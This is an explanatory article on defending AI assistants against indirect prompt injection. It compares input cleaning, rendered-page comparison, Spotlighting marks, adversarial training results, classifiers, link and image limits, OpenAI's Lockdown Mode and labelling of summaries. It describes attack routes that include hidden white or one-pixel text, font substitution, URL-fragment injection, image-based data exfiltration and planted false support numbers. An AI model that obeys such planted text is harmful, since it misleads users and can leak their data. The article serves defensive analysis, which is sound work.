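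Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but says they aren't always possible. For example, nobody has a deterministic way to detect injections. The company therefore combines deterministic defences with non-deterministic ones and assumes that some injections will succeed. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, its advice to other developers, lists the drawbacks of this approach, including delays, more computing, more complicated engineering, constant upkeep, and legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Microsoft puts no figures on these, so we mostly have to judge how burdensome a defence is from how it works.

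### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

The cheapest defence is to delete characters that don't appear on a screen. A short program can remove them before the text reaches the model, so the model never receives an instruction written entirely in those characters. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude apparently did this when FireTail tested them. The program has to be selective, because some invisible characters join the parts of an emoji or control how Persian letters connect. It also doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary letters and hidden as white text on a white background.

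To find ordinary letters that a page's styling hides, a program has to work out how a browser would display them. LayerX recommends looking for text that matches its background, is almost transparent, is smaller than five pixels or lies off the screen. It also recommends checking whether a page hides an unusually large share of its content.

In Saxton's test with a fake council page, checks like these should have caught three of the four instructions that reached the model. One was in a block marked not to be displayed, one was in white text on a white background, and one was in a one-pixel element. The fourth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants, which a filter for hidden text would not catch.

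The same filter might have helped with LayerX's font page, even though the danger there was visible to the user. The page's harmless fan fiction was one pixel high and the same colour as the background. Removing it would have left the assistant with little except gibberish, and so with much less reason to call the page safe.

The main drawback of ignoring all hidden text is that an assistant would miss some of what its user wanted to know, because legitimate pages hide text too. Menus stay closed until someone opens them, and many sites include descriptions that only screen readers use. A vendor could instead pass the hidden text to the model with a warning attached, but the model might still follow instructions in the text.

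### Comparing the text with the displayed page

LayerX's most ambitious recommendation is to analyse each page twice. The assistant would extract the text as it does now, then display the page with its fonts and read what a person would see. If the two versions differed significantly, it would treat the page as riskier. On the font page, the extracted text would have contained fan fiction, while the displayed page gave directions for running a command.

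LayerX also suggests inspecting the font file for characters that display as different ones. That check is narrower, but it doesn't require the assistant to read an image of the page.

The comparison should also expose most hidden instructions, because they appear in the extracted text but not on the screen. It can't expose false information that a page displays openly, such as a fraudster's phone number, because the screen and the extracted text would match. It can also be unreliable when the vendor's server fetches the page, since a website can send one version to the server and another to the user.

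Displaying a page takes more time and computing than extracting its text, because the assistant has to load the fonts and styles and then read the result. A browser's built-in assistant can skip the loading, since the browser has already displayed the page for the user. Other vendors could run the full comparison only for questions about whether a page or command is safe, which are probably a small share of requests.

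False alarms may be a bigger problem than speed. Many legitimate sites use fonts that turn letters into icons, or put words inside pictures. LayerX doesn't estimate how many would fail the comparison or say whether Microsoft's fix worked this way. Microsoft warns that images can carry injections too, so reading the displayed page also gives attackers a new opening.

A partial fix that takes fewer resources is to give the model a snapshot that keeps some of the page's structure. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed fewer planted instructions with these snapshots than with plain text, but they failed more often to produce a usable answer.

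### Marking outside text as untrusted

Once the text is ready, the developer can mark it so that the model knows it came from outside. Microsoft calls its method Spotlighting and describes three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole text in a code that the model can read, such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

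In each version, the developer also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Datamarking is attractive for long pages because it puts the reminder in every line rather than only at the start and end.

The extra characters make the input longer, which makes every request slower and more expensive. Encoding can also make summaries less accurate, because a model that makes mistakes decoding the page will repeat them in its summary. Microsoft says the three versions involve different trade-offs between ease of use, protection and the quality of the model's work.

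Spotlighting is still probabilistic because it depends on the model to follow the marks. The experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell give some reason to doubt that it will, since the models they studied seemed to identify the source of text mostly by its style. Marking also doesn't protect against false statements. If a page gives a false new number for a company's support line, the sentence isn't an instruction, and a model that treats it purely as information will still repeat it.

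### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Vendors also train their models to ignore instructions in web pages. This doesn't make the user wait longer or give up a feature, but the vendor has to keep repeating the training as attacks change. Published results improved a great deal during 2026.

In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts.

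If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The real figure was well below that even after 200 attempts, so some test situations must have been easy to break while others held up under repeated attempts. A low average success rate can hide a few situations in which an attacker nearly always succeeds.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), gives results for attacks on browser agents. Without added safeguards, the attacks worked in about 80% of cases against Opus 4.6, but in only one of 148 against the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

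Later in the year, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the security company measured a success rate of 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resistance to injection than in any other area of agent safety.

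| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser agent | 80.41%, or 7.43% with added safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser agent | 0.68%, or 0% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
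| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | About 2.9% |

The zero for Opus 5 is impressive but doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successful attacks about one time in 20. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the external test of indirect injection. If that is the same Gray Swan test, Mythos 5.1's rate should be below 2.0%.

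The figure for OpenAI comes from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. OpenAI reported the score on 7 October, along with 99.99% for direct injection, in which the attacker types into the chat. If 97.13% is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 still worked. The companies used different tests, so the table doesn't show whether OpenAI's model or Anthropic's is safer.

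There is less evidence about Google's newest models. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That suggests the model is strongly resistant, but it could also mean that few other benchmarks have included it.

New models don't always block injections better than old ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them, and found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Attackers who adapt to a defence also succeed more often than fixed tests suggest.

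Most of these results concern agents, so they may not apply to misleading answers. In its September card, Anthropic divides its tests into coding, computer use and browser use, with no separate category for page summaries. An agent that refuses to email a stranger the user's password might still add a false account alert to a summary, because a few extra sentences look much less suspicious.

Saxton's system ignored all four instructions that reached it, but he doesn't rely on that result, calling a model's refusal "a behaviour, not a control". Instead, once any part of his system has read a web page, a separate program stops that part from writing files, running commands or sending anything for the rest of its run. This adds a small delay each time the model uses a tool.

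Saxton's program is a good deterministic defence against five of the six instructions on his test page, which asked for actions such as running a command or sending an email. The sixth asked the assistant to tell him that a £52 service was free. The assistant needs no tool to do that, so the program would not have blocked it, and only the model's own judgement protected him from the false price.

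### Detecting injections

A vendor can add a second system that looks for attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it detects an injection, the application has to block the request or protect the user some other way. Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, a research method that examines the model's internal activity for signs of an injection instead of relying on the words alone.

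Safeguards around a model can make a large difference. In the browser test, they cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.6 from about 80% to about 7%. But the benefit shrinks as models improve. Mythos Preview failed only once without safeguards.

A detector will miss some attacks that use new wording, and it is least useful when the planted text resembles something a legitimate page might contain, such as a notice about a new device on the user's account. If the vendor makes the detector more sensitive, it will block more harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection that quote the phrases it looks for.

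For page summaries, though, a false alarm does fairly little harm, because the user can still read the page. Wrongly blocking a payment or email could cause more trouble, so a vendor can reasonably use a stricter detector on an assistant that only answers in text.

### Limiting links and images in answers

Deterministic defences against user-dependent attacks are most practical after the model has written its answer, when the product decides how to display it. If the product never loads images from addresses on the page, an attacker can't use them to learn who read the summary or to put a QR code in the answer. If it displays links from the page as plain text, the user can't reach a phishing site with one click.

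Microsoft has already made some fixes. After Rehberger showed that an attacker could steal data through images in an assistant's answer, Microsoft blocked that method outright, then looked for variants and stopped its assistant from producing certain untrusted links. In 2026, Permiso's tests found that ChatGPT still loaded images from addresses supplied by the pages it summarized.

These limits don't stop the attacker from giving the user a phone number or a command to type, and a user can still copy an address from plain text. Links are also often useful, particularly for comparing products or finding the source of a claim. A reasonable compromise might be to keep links to the site the user is reading and show the full address of any other site before opening it, which would add an occasional extra click.

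### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a much stricter version of the same approach. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its business, education and healthcare plans. It is meant for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations, and it is off unless a user or administrator turns it on.

The setting limits browsing to stored pages, turns off agent mode and deep research (a feature that investigates a subject across many websites), stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and may keep images out of ordinary answers. OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic because they remove the tools an attacker would use to send data out, rather than relying on the model to use those tools carefully.

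The setting makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. Search results may be out of date or missing, and the shopping agent doesn't work. OpenAI lets people turn the setting off for a single chat, which makes it less inconvenient but also lets them remove the protection when it interferes with what they want to do.

Willison wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". He has argued that an AI system is especially dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Lockdown Mode mainly removes the last of these.

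In a user-dependent attack, the user can send the data, so the software doesn't have to. Restrictions on ChatGPT's network access can't stop someone from phoning a fraudster and reading out a login code. The setting also doesn't protect the accuracy of answers, and OpenAI doesn't list clickable links in answers among the features the setting disables.

Even for data theft, the guarantee applies only to the channels that OpenAI has closed. Connected apps may still leak information, and the setting doesn't change network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant. The restrictions had also failed to cover the HTML preview, where researchers reported a flaw in November.

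### Labelling the page's words

Figueroa proposes separating the assistant's own words from material it took from the source, which would address the false alerts more directly. A reader who could see that a warning about their Google password came from an email would have good reason to distrust it.

Labeling the text that comes from a web page is easy when the assistant quotes the page exactly, but harder when it summarizes. The model writes every sentence of a summary itself, and the planted text may have influenced any of them. If the vendor asks the model to label its own sentences, the page could contain a hidden instruction to label them wrongly.

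Microsoft's FIDES, a research system for agents, deals with a similar problem outside the model. It uses information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. The safest way to apply this idea to a page summary would be to treat the whole answer as untrusted. The product could show the answer in a frame with the website's name and a fixed statement that real account alerts never appear there. Since ordinary software would draw the frame, the page couldn't remove it.

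Such a frame would cost little to build or run, but it would take up some space, and people might stop noticing it. It also couldn't separate an accurate sentence from a planted one in the same summary, although it would at least stop the vendor from appearing to vouch for both.

OpenAI already uses fixed labels for some other risks. Alongside Lockdown Mode, it announced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. In Codex, the label appears, with an explanation of the risks, on the setting that gives the coding assistant internet access. OpenAI plans to remove a label when it decides its protections are good enough for general use.

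### Declining to call a page safe

LayerX's last recommendation is that an assistant shouldn't say a page is safe if it couldn't check how the page looks when displayed. Ordinary software could detect whether the product had displayed the page and add a fixed notice if it hadn't. Training and instructions could also steer the model away from the word "safe", but this would sometimes fail. A vendor could do both within its existing product, with almost no effect on speed.

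The fix would make the assistant's answers less satisfying. An assistant that reads only text would have to qualify its verdict on every page, even though nearly all of those pages would be harmless. It could still help by pointing out a suspicious web address or explaining what a command does when the user types it into the chat. But it would have to stop offering general reassurance, for which it had no proper basis.

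### When the harmful outcome is a person's decision

As a final defence, Microsoft asks the user to approve actions that it can't otherwise make safe. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This works fairly well because the user can compare the draft with what they meant to say.

In a user-dependent attack, the attacker is trying to get the user's approval, so asking for it again adds little protection. No setting in the assistant can block a phone call or stop someone from typing in another program.

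Deterministic defences can still help earlier in an attack. They can guarantee that certain characters never reach the model, that an answer contains no clickable link, or that the website's name appears beside a summary, but not that the summary is true or that a person will read the label. Those outcomes depend on the model's resistance to hidden instructions and the user's attention, which make them more likely but not certain.

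Vendors therefore have a fair point when they say they can't promise to prevent this harm, but they may still be able to reduce it. Similarly, brake lights prevent some collisions even though car makers can't guarantee that drivers will brake in time.

### Would closing a route help users?

Google told FireTail that removing invisible characters would not make users less prone to social engineering. This is probably right in a narrow sense, because a filter doesn't make anyone more sceptical. But users could still come to less harm if fewer deceptions reached them.

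Whether a fix would let fewer attacks through depends on what attackers can do instead. Google's prediction is strongest for web pages the attacker controls, where white text or a long paragraph that few people read would work almost as well.

It is weaker for the calendar invitations that FireTail tested. An event title is plain text with no colour or size settings, so an attacker can't hide extra words by making them white or tiny. Without invisible characters, the user would see the whole title. The attacker could still put a false message in the event's description, but it would be less prominent there and the user has a chance of noticing.

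HashJack is an even better example, because it let an attacker exploit a bank's real website. A vendor could stop passing the part of the address after the # sign to the assistant. Some sites use that part to record which section of a page someone is viewing, so the assistant would occasionally lose a little context. The attacker could no longer use the bank's genuine page as it is, and would have to build a convincing copy or add text to the real one, both of which are harder.

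Other vendors' repairs suggest that fixing the problem takes a reasonable amount of work. Microsoft even dealt with the font trick, which probably takes more work to detect properly than invisible characters or HashJack. Google may have more work to do because of how it built Gemini, but it gave FireTail a different reason for not blocking the attack.

None of these companies has published evidence that its repair reduced fraud, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even a small benefit would probably justify the repairs for invisible characters and the end of a web address, because users would give up almost nothing. The case for displaying and comparing every page is much less clear, because it would slow down all users to catch a trick that criminals may rarely use. Having assistants answer "is this page safe?" more cautiously would remove most of the danger and be far less of a burden.
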